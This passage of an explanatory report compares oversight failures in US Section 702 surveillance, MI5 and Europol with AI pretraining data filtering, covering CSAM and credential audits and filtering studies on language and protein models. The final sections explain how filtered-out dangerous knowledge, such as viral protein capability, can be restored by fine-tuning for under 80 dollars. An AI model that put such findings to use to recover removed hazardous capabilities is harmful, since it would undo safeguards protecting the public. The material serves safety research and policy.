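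| Reporting year | FBI search terms concerning Americans | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Not given here |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Down 52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Down 90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Up 34% |

The count had already halved before the 2024 law, which suggests the FBI's own changes were having an effect. ODNI says the count remains low "in large part" because of technical and policy controls and the caution of individual staff. It describes the 2025 increase as slight, which seems to understate a rise of a third.

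A bigger pool of data does not obviously explain the rise. The FBI received messages from 3.67% of Section 702 targets in 2024 and 3.02% in 2025, but the total number of targets grew, so the FBI received messages from between 10,000 and 11,000 targets in each year.

The table counts distinct search terms. If three agents search for the Ohio woman's email address twice each, the FBI counts one term. If one agent searches once for her name, her phone number and two email addresses, the FBI counts four. The total is therefore not the number of Americans the FBI searched for or the number of searches it ran. It also includes terms for American companies and for people the FBI presumes are American without knowing their nationality.

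Removing repeats lowers the count, but batch jobs raise it. If an agent runs 50 terms together, and 49 belong to foreigners and one to an American, FBI systems count all 50 as searches for Americans. ODNI explains that this is partly a safeguard, because it applies the stricter rules, such as the written justification, to the whole batch. Overcounting is better for the people being searched than missing the one American, but it also means that some of the 7,413 terms probably belonged to foreigners.

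The difference between the 278,000 improper searches and the 7,413 figure does not measure the improvement. The first figure covers only searches that broke the rules and may include the same term many times, while the second covers both lawful and unlawful searches and counts each term once.

The FBI's figures also leave out the other agencies. In 2025 the NSA, the CIA and the NCTC together reported 7,724 terms for searching the contents of Americans' communications, about twice as many as in 2023. The NSA counts terms it has approved, whether or not anyone used them. It also ran an estimated 8,328 searches of only metadata (information about a message, such as who sent it and when).

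### When is a filter a search?

The most serious objection to the FBI's count is that the FBI did not log some searches. Suppose an agent searches for the foreign supplier's email address, which requires none of the special approvals needed to search for Americans. The search returns 4,000 messages, and the software offers a drop-down menu of the participants. The agent picks the Ohio woman and sees all her correspondence with the supplier. If the agent had typed her name into the search box, all the 2024 rules would have applied.

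The FBI had a tool of this kind. Overseers at the Justice Department learned of it in August 2024, and the public learned of it in September 2025, when a FISC opinion from that March was released. According to the Brennan Center, the FBI did not count searches for Americans made with the tool, record the reasons for them or obtain the required approvals, and nobody audited them. The Justice Department told the court that it had turned the tool off in early 2025.

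The defence of the tool is that the agent had already retrieved the supplier's messages lawfully. Choosing a participant only narrows the results, and may spare other people from having an agent read their mail. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that, according to the PCLOB staff report, the government did not originally regard choosing a participant as a separate query. The Justice Department later concluded that it was.

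The department's later view seems right. In 2019 the appeal court described a query as searching data with a specific term to find or retrieve information, and observed that reading messages one at a time "would consume untold resources". An agent reading through 4,000 messages from the supplier might never reach the woman's, but can find them immediately with the menu. Sorting the messages by date is different because it does not pick out an American. Any limit on searching, including one on AI prompts, depends on a sensible definition of a search.

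The missing searches leave the size of the fall in 2024 uncertain. The reported 5,518 is a minimum, and no one can reconstruct the true number if the FBI kept no usable record. The distortion could be small if few agents used the menu or if they had used it just as much in earlier years, but it could be large if agents turned to the menu because an ordinary search had become more trouble. The compliance rate for that year is also uncertain, since auditors could not check the missing searches for violations.

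One tool had been turned off, but when the FISC renewed Section 702 collection in March 2026, the judge objected to filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies were using. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reported that the government had until 16 April to correct the problem or appeal, and that the Justice Department was appealing. The American Prospect (2026), citing *The New York Times*, wrote that the ruling required the agencies to rebuild the tools to follow the rules on searching for Americans.

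Accounts of the newer tools conflict. The Volokh Conspiracy's summary says the FBI now records and restricts each use of one tool as if it were several separate queries. The Brennan Center, relying on press reports about the 2026 opinion, says the FBI kept using a similar tool without following the 2024 rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. If the Brennan Center is right, the 2025 counts for the FBI, the NSA and the CIA are also too low.

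The opinion would probably resolve much of this, but it is still secret. The 2024 law sets a 180-day deadline for reviewing significant FISC opinions for release. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that this deadline passed in September. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to conceal its own misconduct. On 24 November, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued ODNI for the opinion.

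### Did the reforms work?

The government has considerable evidence on its side. Its fact sheet reports an FBI compliance rate of 98.9% and says that reviewers check every logged search for an American. The PCLOB staff report gives 98.5%. If those rates applied to all 7,413 terms in 2025, they would imply roughly 80 to 110 violations, far fewer than in 2020 or 2021. Critics accept part of this. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, Goitein (2026) told a Senate committee on behalf of the Brennan Center that the known rate of FBI violations appeared to have fallen since the 2024 law, but she objected that nobody knew the rate for searches made with the filtering tool.

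The Justice Department's inspector general was also cautious in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress had ordered in the 2024 law. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reported that investigators examined only a one-year period and would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past". They urged the FBI to keep up its training and internal controls so that the progress would last.

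The PCLOB staff inferred that the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches, but also worried that agents had become reluctant to run proper ones. An agent who fears losing access to the data, or a supervisor who fears losing a bonus, has a reason to avoid borderline searches. The statistics cannot show how many of the avoided searches would have been useful, so a lower count is not always an improvement.

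Searches can also help the people they concern. ODNI classified 786 of the FBI's search terms in 2025 as primarily intended to protect the American being searched for, such as a possible victim of foreign hackers. A search may show that someone who shares a terrorist's name and has similar travel habits is a different person, which lets the FBI stop investigating. These uses are a reason to permit some searches, but they do not determine who should approve them.

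### Should the FBI need a warrant?

Goitein and other critics want a judge to decide. Under the Brennan Center's proposal, agents would need a warrant or an individual FISA order before reading an American's messages obtained under Section 702. If the government had set out to read the Ohio woman's email, it would have needed an individual order. Critics think it should not avoid that requirement by collecting the supplier's messages and then searching them for her.

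A federal court in New York accepted part of this argument. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ watchdog to review FBI data retrieval uses under contested spying authority* (2025) reported that the court concluded that looking through stored Section 702 data is a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. A query would therefore need its own justification even if the original collection was lawful. Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) discusses the case. The FISC, by contrast, has repeatedly approved procedures that let agents search for Americans without a warrant.

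Intelligence officials reply that a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations. The FBI would also struggle to get a warrant to search for the victim of a hacking attempt, because it is unlikely to have probable cause against them. The victim could consent to the search, but the FBI would have to identify and contact them first. The FBI is more likely to be able to get a warrant when it already suspects the person. In 2025 it used 3,934 terms to search for Americans who were subjects or targets of its investigations, about half of the year's total.

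Even for those searches, the number of applications could be a problem. The FISC's individual orders covered an estimated 606 targets in 2025, far fewer than the 3,934 terms. That comparison overstates the gap, since one suspect may account for ten terms and agents would need an order only if a search found messages they wanted to read. But many searches come early in an investigation, when an agent has a reason to look but not yet probable cause. Requiring an order would prevent some of those searches, which is what supporters of a warrant intend and what officials consider the main danger.

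Congress has not resolved the dispute over warrants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that the administration asked lawmakers in November to restore Section 702. As of 18 November, lawmakers had not decided whether to include the restoration in the annual defence bill. Advocacy groups oppose using that bill and want a warrant requirement.

The FBI's record gives some reason to doubt that a warrant rule alone would be enough. Between 2018 and 2024, Section 702 already required agents to get a court order before reading the results of a search for an American if the search was not designed to find foreign intelligence and was made in an open criminal investigation unrelated to national security. Goitein testified that the FBI never complied with this requirement. The 2024 ban on searching only for evidence of a crime has exceptions for threats to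 life and for legal duties to preserve or hand over evidence. FBI searches to meet those legal duties rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, which ODNI attributes to changes in the number and type of court cases.

A warrant rule would also depend on the software detecting when an agent was searching for an American. If choosing the Ohio woman from a drop-down menu did not count as a query, an agent could read her email without applying for a warrant, just as agents in 2024 could search without writing down a reason or getting an attorney's approval.

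## Why did the limits on collecting, keeping and naming fail?

FBI agents broke the search rules while using systems that could have enforced them. In the NSA's upstream collection from internet cables, by contrast, the equipment often could not separate one email from the data around it, which caused legal trouble from 2011 until 2017.

### Messages that arrived in bundles

Until 2017, the upstream equipment scanned traffic for a target's selector and collected whatever contained it. That included "about" messages, which mention a target's address but are not to or from the target. If the Ohio woman emailed the supplier's address to a colleague in Iowa, the NSA could collect her email even though both were in the United States and neither was a target. This could happen only if the email crossed an international link that the NSA was monitoring or passed through a foreign server, as some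 domestic email does.

The FISC had approved certain kinds of "about" collection without knowing that the equipment collected whole "transactions", meaning sets of data packets that a device can read together. A transaction may hold one email or many. For instance, a webmail service may send several messages at once when someone opens their inbox. If one message in a transaction of twenty mentioned the supplier's address, the NSA collected all twenty.

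The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011 records that the NSA had been collecting bundles since before the court first approved Section 702 collection in 2008. The government disclosed the practice in a letter of 2 May 2011, while the court was reviewing that year's renewal. It was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. In 2009 the court had learned that the NSA was routinely searching bulk telephone records without meeting the required standard. Soon afterwards it learned that a programme for collecting internet metadata had gathered unauthorized data from the start.

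To find out how many domestic messages it held, the NSA manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions it had collected upstream in the first half of 2011. The sample contained 5,081 bundles. Ten of them held at least one wholly domestic message, meaning that the sender and all the recipients were in the United States. The reviewers could not tell whether another 224 did.

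The NSA estimated from this review that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles a year containing a wholly domestic message. The court applied the same rate to transactions holding a single message and calculated that up to 46,000 of them a year could be wholly domestic. That figure is rough, because it rests on ten cases and on the NSA's statement that the rate for single messages should be no higher than the rate for bundles. Before the review, the government said that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream collection, apparently because nobody had counted them.

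Section 702 forbids an agency from intentionally collecting a message that it knows, at the time, to be wholly domestic. The government argued that the NSA had collected domestic messages unintentionally because its filters had failed. The court disagreed, since the equipment was working as designed and the NSA now knew what it would collect. But the equipment could not determine, at the moment of collection, whether any particular message was domestic, so the court held that the NSA's targeting rules met the statute, although the agency had "circumvented the spirit" of it. This was a weakness in the law itself, because an agency could comply while knowing it would collect thousands of wholly domestic messages, provided its equipment could not identify them individually.

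The court rejected the NSA's rules for keeping the bundles. Under the NSA's proposal, an analyst who wanted to use one message in a bundle had to check that message but could ignore the rest. If someone noticed a wholly domestic message, the NSA would destroy the entire bundle. Otherwise, the bundle would go back into the database for at least five years, with no mark to warn the next analyst. The court found that this approach "tends to maximize the retention" of irrelevant information, and that it violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment.

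A technical limit had forced the NSA to collect whole bundles, but the agency had chosen how to handle them afterwards. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court suggested that the NSA could restrict access to specially trained analysts, mark the bundles or delete them sooner. The government adopted versions of all three, which the court approved in its *Memorandum Opinion* of 30 November 2011. The NSA would segregate the riskiest bundles, those travelling to or from the account of someone who was in the United States or whose location was unknown. Only analysts trained to spot domestic messages could open them. The time limit for all upstream internet data fell from five years to two. The NSA also promised not to search this data for Americans.

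### How the 2011 remedy broke down

NSA analysts repeatedly broke the ban on searching, although it was the easiest part of the remedy to understand. The agency's inspector general found improper searches in the first three months of 2015, and its compliance staff found more in later periods. The government reported the violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court on 24 October 2016, two days before the deadline for that year's renewal. It had not mentioned the internal reviews at a hearing on 4 October. In its opinion of 26 April 2017, the court said it had blamed this omission on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA.

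The government said that human error was the main cause, but the software made those errors more likely. Some tools searched several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst opted out, much as the FBI's systems once did with Section 702 data. Other tools were not connected to the system the NSA used to audit searches. In March 2017, more than five years after the ban began, the agency was still completing a list of the systems that held upstream data and the tools that could search it. Without a complete list, it could hardly enforce the ban.

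Since about 2012, analysts using one tool had also been searching other Section 702 data for Americans without the required approval. The NSA checked six months of searches for Americans whom it was already targeting under other parts of FISA, and estimated that 85% broke the rules. Many of these searches repeated the same term for different dates, so they affected fewer people than the rate might suggest. The agency could not trace the consequences because its intelligence reports cite their source messages but not the searches that found them.

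Segregation worked little better. No analyst was ever trained to work with the segregated bundles, so they were effectively locked away rather than reviewed. An error between April 2015 and January 2016 may also have left some risky bundles outside the segregated store. The government first told the court that it could have affected about 1.3% of upstream internet collection, then corrected the figure to 3.7%.

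The NSA eventually narrowed its collection, announcing on 28 April 2017 that it would stop collecting messages that were only "about" a target (NSA, 2017). Its equipment still could not exclude all of these messages without also excluding some to or from targets, so the agency probably lost intelligence that it was entitled to collect. It could still take a bundle of messages, but only if the target was a party to every message in it. The new rule excluded bundles belonging to people abroad who were not targets, which had numbered at least 1.3 million a year in 2011.

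The NSA also agreed to destroy the upstream internet data collected up to 17 March 2017 and held in its main repositories. This could take a year, and back-up copies would remain until they expired as usual. The NSA could keep finished reports and completed transcripts based on the data.

In return, the court allowed the NSA to search the new, narrower upstream collection for Americans under the same rules as other Section 702 data. This ended the ban that analysts had broken, and the narrower collection left out most of the material that had made the ban necessary. Narrowing the collection dealt with both the improper searches and the domestic messages in the database, while better training might have reduced the searches but would have left the messages there.

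The 2018 renewal of Section 702 still let the government restart "about" collection after giving 30 days' notice, as Goitein (2022) pointed out in *Comments to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The law now forbids such collection.

### Deletion that missed some copies

Once a message on the NSA's Master Purge List is due for deletion, every system that holds a copy is supposed to delete it. In July 2015 the government told the court that one database had not been doing so. On 5 October it reported that the NSA had removed the records, but on 28 October it said that the removal was incomplete because of a technical malfunction. The NSA finished removing the records in early 2016. Some had been on the list since 2011.

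Two other systems, which the NSA used for compliance work, had kept material that the agency should have deleted. This included communications between lawyers and clients that contained neither foreign intelligence nor evidence of a crime. The NSA did not finish clearing the systems until September 2016, fourteen months after the government first reported the problem. Copies can easily build up in compliance systems because staff who investigate a breach need some record of what the agency wrongly obtained.

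The CIA used a software script to find the messages it had to delete from one storage system, but the script missed some. Staff discovered the fault only while investigating a separate incident from December 2016. They then found similar faults in other scripts, and then another deletion error in late March 2017.

These were technical failures, but organisational failures let them continue. A system that fails to delete a record looks normal to the people using it, so someone has to check that deletion works. The agencies could, for example, have put known records on the list and searched for them a week later. Instead, some faults lasted for years. Reporting was also slow. The government blamed a five-month delay in reporting one set of incomplete deletions partly on a reorganisation of NSA offices, and the court complained that it failed "too often" to report breaches promptly.

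Sometimes the NSA knew it had collected messages improperly but could not tell which ones. The error that began in April 2015 also made the upstream equipment collect from accounts that only partly matched an authorized selector. The agency identified some of the wrongly collected items with certainty. For the rest, it could only define a larger group that might include them, and it put the whole group on the purge list.

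The NSA made the same choice on a much larger scale in 2018. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, telephone companies kept the records of who had called whom, and the NSA could obtain those connected with a particular target under a court order. In June 2018 the agency announced that, because of irregularities in the companies' data, it had received some records it had no authority to have. It could not separate these from the records it had obtained lawfully, so in May it had begun deleting all the call records it had acquired under the law since 2015.

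The fault was technical and began outside the NSA, which could do little to check each record against the order that authorized it. The ODNI report for 2025 adds that the NSA suspended the programme in August 2019 and deleted the records it had acquired. The legal authority expired in March 2020.

Deleting everything reliably solves the problem when an agency cannot separate good records from bad, but it is practical only if the agency can do without the good ones. It also requires the information to be stored as separate records, and a trained model does not store most of what it has learned that way.

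### Data that nobody could account for

To delete information on time, an agency has to know what it holds and how old it is. The FISC's 2017 opinion raised doubts about whether the FBI knew this, as raw Section 702 information appeared to be staying on some of its systems indefinitely. The government had promised in December 2016 to explain but still had not done so nearly four months later, and the court ordered it to provide the information.

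A more serious case arose at MI5, Britain's domestic security service. British law allowed ministers to approve interception warrants only if satisfactory arrangements existed for limiting copies of the material and destroying it once nobody needed it. MI5 kept some of its material in computer systems where it could not be confident that staff were reviewing and deleting it on time. In early 2019 it reported the problem to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees surveillance.

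Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services. On 30 January 2023 the tribunal ruled that there had been serious failings from late 2014 until April 2019. Ministers had approved warrants unlawfully during that period because the safeguards they relied on were not in place. The tribunal also criticized the Home Office, the ministry responsible for MI5, for not making adequate enquiries.

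The causes were mainly organisational. MI5 had rules on deletion, and people inside the service knew of the risk years before it told the commissioner. The warrant system depended on MI5's own assurances, so ministers kept approving applications. The tribunal declared the conduct unlawful but would not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the material, because that might damage national security. An agency that lets unlawful data mix with valuable data for long enough may therefore end up keeping both.

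Europol, the European Union's police agency, could process personal data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses. But national police forces were sending it very large datasets, such as the contents of seized devices, which mentioned many people nobody had yet categorized. Europol kept this data while working through it, and the rules set no clear time limit.

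The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, opened an inquiry in 2019 and formally admonished Europol in 2020. Europol's response did not satisfy the supervisor, which in January 2022 ordered it to categorize the people in any new dataset within six months or erase the data. Europol had a year to do the same for the datasets it already held.

EU lawmakers changed the rules before that year ended. A regulation that took effect in June 2022 gave Europol 18 months to sort new datasets and allowed it to extend that period to three years. Transitional provisions also let it keep using older data that the supervisor had told it to sort or erase.

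Critics can reasonably say that lawmakers legalized a breach instead of ending it, but the original rule was also hard to follow. It required Europol to know who people were before it kept their data, even though finding that out was often the purpose of the analysis. The American five-year limit for unread messages avoids this problem by letting an agency keep information before anyone has judged it, but a great deal of irrelevant information then stays in the database. Europol's supervisor wanted a much shorter period, and lawmakers chose one in between.

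### Names in reports

In 2017 a political dispute arose over the unmasking of Americans' names in intelligence reports. After the 2016 election, American agencies had reported on foreign officials' contacts with people close to President-elect Donald Trump. Republicans accused officials in the outgoing Obama administration of unmasking Trump's associates for political reasons. They pointed to a leak in early 2017 about phone calls between the Russian ambassador and Michael Flynn, Trump's choice for national security adviser.

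In 2020 Attorney General William Barr asked a federal prosecutor, John Bash, to review the unmasking requests. Bash found no evidence that senior officials had made them for political or other improper reasons. Stricter rules on requests would not have prevented the Flynn leak, because the FBI's account of the calls had named Flynn from the start, so whoever told the press did not need to unmask him. Masking reduces the number of people who learn a name, but any of them can still pass it on.

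The dispute led to better records. Under 2018 guidance from the Director of National Intelligence, all 18 US intelligence agencies and offices must document each request for a name and who approved it. Requests for the names of a new president's transition team members need extra approvals between the election and the inauguration. The guidance did not change the test for releasing a name.

The table uses ODNI's figures. The first three rows cover intelligence from every source, and the last three cover NSA reports that draw on Section 702.

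| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to unmask, all agencies | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
| Requests approved, at least in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Requests denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |
| NSA reports with a masked American identity | 3,099 | 2,807 | 2,423 |
| NSA reports that openly named an American | 1,243 | 1,531 | 2,000 |
| American identities the NSA unmasked on request | 31,330 | 12,873 | 24,487 |

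The 2025 request figures omit one agency, so the true total was probably higher. One request can cover several names. A single report about foreign hackers caused the high number of unmasked identities in 2023, and another did so in 2025.

Agencies refused fewer than 2% of requests outright in 2025. That may mean officials ask only when they have good reason, or that approval is close to automatic. The totals don't show how strong the requests were, so an outside reviewer would have to read a sample of the written justifications to find out.

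The number of reports that name Americans openly has had less attention, and it rose by about 60% in two years. In 2025 about half of the NSA's Section 702 reports that referred to an American named at least one openly, compared with less than a third in 2023. Nobody has to request these names, so they are not counted in the unmasking figures, and a decline in unmasking would not necessarily mean that fewer officials were seeing Americans' names. The NSA must still have a permitted reason to include the names, and some of them belong to companies.

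Masking also doesn't restrict people who can see the original messages. In March 2016 Justice Department reviewers discovered that the FBI had given private contractors working for another part of the government access to raw FISA information. The contractors were supposed to help with analysis, but they could see far more than the FBI's requests required, and they could still see it after they had finished the work. The FBI ended their access that April.

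The two organisations had signed a written agreement on the contractors' access, so this was not a software fault or one person's mistake. The court thought that the arrangement "seems to have been the result of deliberate decisionmaking". Nobody told the court about it until 2016. The judge presumed that FBI lawyers had written or reviewed the agreement, and noted that it could not override the minimization procedures.

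## How much dangerous or sensitive material can be found and removed before training?

A developer's best chance to delete dangerous or sensitive material is before training, when the corpus is still a collection of separate pages and pictures and any one of them can be removed without damaging the rest. The hard part is finding that material. Software does nearly all the searching, and it misses some of what should be removed and flags some of what should stay.

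### What audits have found

Thiel's 2023 report on LAION-5B, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several ways of searching for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). One was hash matching, in which software computes a short code from each image and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical copy of a file, while a perceptual hash usually also matches a resized copy. Thiel also looked for images similar to known ones and ran classifiers, which are programs trained to sort items into categories.

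The search turned up 3,226 suspected images, and outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them when 404 Media reported the findings. The suspected images made up fewer than one in a million of the dataset's entries. They came from many different sources, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, so leaving out a few notorious websites would not have been enough. LAION later released a cleaned version that omitted thousands of links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*.

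To protect people's privacy, CommonPool's curators used software to detect faces in the images, and the download program blurs those faces unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues estimate that the software missed at least 100 million real faces. In the curators' own tests, it found about 91% of faces, nearly as many as the 94% or so found by a commercial product, but even a small failure rate leaves many faces exposed among 12.8 billion images. The dataset also lists the location of each detected face, which would help anyone who wanted to collect faces.

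Web pages contain working passwords too. In *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (2025), Leon described a scan of Common Crawl for passwords and API keys, the codes that let one program use another company's service. The Stack gives the count as 11,908, from 400 terabytes of compressed data covering 38.3 million web domains. Programmers had typed many of these into the pages' code instead of storing them on a server. Leon scanned Common Crawl, not the Chinese company DeepSeek's own corpus, so the title overstates the finding. DeepSeek may have removed some of the keys before training.

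Known pictures, faces and keys have features that software can look for. Hazardous text is harder to recognize, because a dangerous laboratory protocol uses much the same words as a harmless one.

### How a filter works

The filter O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance* begins with a keyword screen. A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. Software then checked every document in the corpus and passed those with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total. The screen would flag the virology protocol, but it might also flag a newspaper article about an outbreak.

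A classifier then scores each document that failed for how likely it is to contain the unwanted material. In this case the classifier was a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples. Because it processes whole passages, it can often distinguish the newspaper article from the protocol, which a word list cannot do.

The developer chooses a threshold and acts on everything that scores above it. A low threshold catches more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones, so the choice depends on which mistake the developer would rather make. The NSA's "clearly not relevant" rule tends to favour keeping messages, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed documents when in doubt.

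A developer can then do one of several things with the flagged text:

- **Removal** takes the whole document out of the corpus, including any harmless parts.
- **Redaction** replaces only the flagged words with a placeholder. It suits a patient's name or a password, and resembles the agencies' masking of names.
- **Loss masking** leaves the words in place but does not train the model to predict them. (It has nothing to do with masking identities.) The training software ignores the model's mistakes on those words, so they cause no adjustment to the weights.

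Loss masking keeps sentences intact, so the model can still learn from the harmless words around the flagged ones. However, the flagged words remain in the model's context, and it may learn something from them. Redaction prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Filtering takes little computing compared with training. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used an estimated 0.83% of the computing that went into training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips. The classifier would probably have used more than ten times as much computing if it had examined every document instead of only those the keyword screen selected.

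### Small error rates in a large corpus

Suppose a corpus contains 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), of which 0.1%, or 10 billion, are hazardous. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous tokens and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any filter. The filter leaves 500 million hazardous tokens in the corpus (5% of 10 billion) and discards about 100 billion harmless ones (1% of 9.99 trillion). The table compares this filter with a stricter one.

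| | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tokens left in | 500 million | 100 million |
| Harmless tokens discarded | About 100 billion | About 500 billion |
| Share of discarded text that is hazardous | About 9% | About 2% |

Most of the text that either filter removes is harmless, because the original data contained far more harmless text than harmful text. A second, more careful classifier could recover some of it and would only have to examine the flagged text.

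Five hundred million tokens would fill roughly 4,000 books. They would be scattered through the corpus at about one token in 20,000, but models can learn from small amounts of scattered text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the early language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that happened to contain a few French phrases.

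A developer could estimate how much a filter has missed by having people read a random sample of the text it kept, as the NSA did in 2011 to count domestic messages. The estimate would be rough, because a sample of 50,000 documents from the corpus in the example would contain only two or three hazardous ones, if documents were all about the same length.

Amazon's search for abuse images mostly flagged harmless material. The company scans public web data for known images before using it to train models. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) disclosed that the scans flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, about one in 250, and the rest were false alarms.

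This was a reasonable way to clean a corpus. Amazon deleted everything the scans flagged, and a million harmless items are a small loss from a web-scale collection. But American companies must also report suspected abuse material to a tipline at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and Amazon reported every flagged item before the human review. A Bloomberg investigation, carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), quoted the tipline's director calling the company "really an outlier".

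The reports also misled the public. None of the 380,000 that Amazon filed in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material, but Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI", so many people took them as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blamed both the ambiguous form and Amazon, whose reports did not include the images or even their hashes. NCMEC said it learned of the false alarms only in January 2026. Amazon has since withdrawn the mistaken reports and says it has greatly reduced the error rate.

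Amazon had set a low threshold to avoid missing anything. That made sense for deciding what to delete, but it should have used a stricter threshold or had people check the results before sending reports to investigators. Amazon's figures also do not cover the images its scans missed, and a search for known images cannot find new ones.

### What filtering does to a language model

To find out whether a filter works, a developer has to train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the original, then compare them. Chen, Tucker and colleagues did this at Anthropic for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and on harmless ones about science, code and prose.

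The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the dangerous questions correctly, and the filtered model answered 30.8%. Random guessing would get about 25% right, so the unfiltered model scored 8.7 percentage points above chance and the filtered model scored 5.8. Anthropic described this as a 33% reduction because the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points.

Subtracting the chance score is the right way to measure knowledge, but it makes a small change look large here because the unfiltered model knew little about the subject. The experiment shows that a filter can reduce dangerous knowledge without a significant loss on the harmless tests, but not how well the same filter would work on a model that could answer most of the questions on the dangerous subject.

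The experiment also showed that a classifier can do well in preliminary tests and poorly in practice. Of the six kinds that Chen and colleagues tried, the most accurate in those tests was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions about what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a small model for the main scan and tried the large one as a second check. With the second check added, the trained model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A likely reason is that the preliminary tests used documents written by a chatbot, which differ from real web pages. In the end, they used the small model alone.

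*Deep Ignorance* reported a much bigger effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights, and stopped once the unfiltered one could answer half the questions on a public test of dual-use biology. The filtered models scored close to chance, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering was much less selective than the two-stage design suggests. For most of the training data, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document that failed the keyword screen, 8.42% of the total. In one version, for the last part of training, they kept documents that failed the keyword screen but passed the classifier, so that the model would still be trained on a normal amount of science.

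The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after a model has learned the material usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models had improved but were "still well below the no-filtering baseline", O'Brien wrote in a forum post.

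Both experiments flagged whole documents. Rathi and Radford tried flagging individual tokens, so that a long article with one dangerous paragraph would lose only that paragraph. Their models were too small to have real weapons knowledge, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, and did less damage to biology knowledge.

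The largest model tested had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. Filtering also worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than these. A poor classifier could still work if the researchers lowered its threshold and used enough computing.

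Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, the opposite of the common worry among developers that a model ignorant of a subject will not recognize a question it should refuse. But medicine may be easier to filter than weapons knowledge, because it is a large field with its own vocabulary, while the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon overlaps heavily with ordinary microbiology.

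### A filter undone for about 80 dollars

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model trains on chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learns to fill in missing ones. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. Developers usually release the models' weights openly, and the main safeguard has been filtering the training data.

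Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, tested that safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered data. The narrowest filters removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%.

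The filters selectively limited the models' performance on viral proteins. The researchers compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Much of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, and the evidence for other viral families was weaker.

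Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance at every model size. The largest model cost the most to restore, at $47 to $79 for 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip. That price excludes finding the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases. The fine-tuning slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins.

The cost rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. They trained only one model of each kind, so the trend is uncertain. They measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, not whether anyone could use the models to cause harm.

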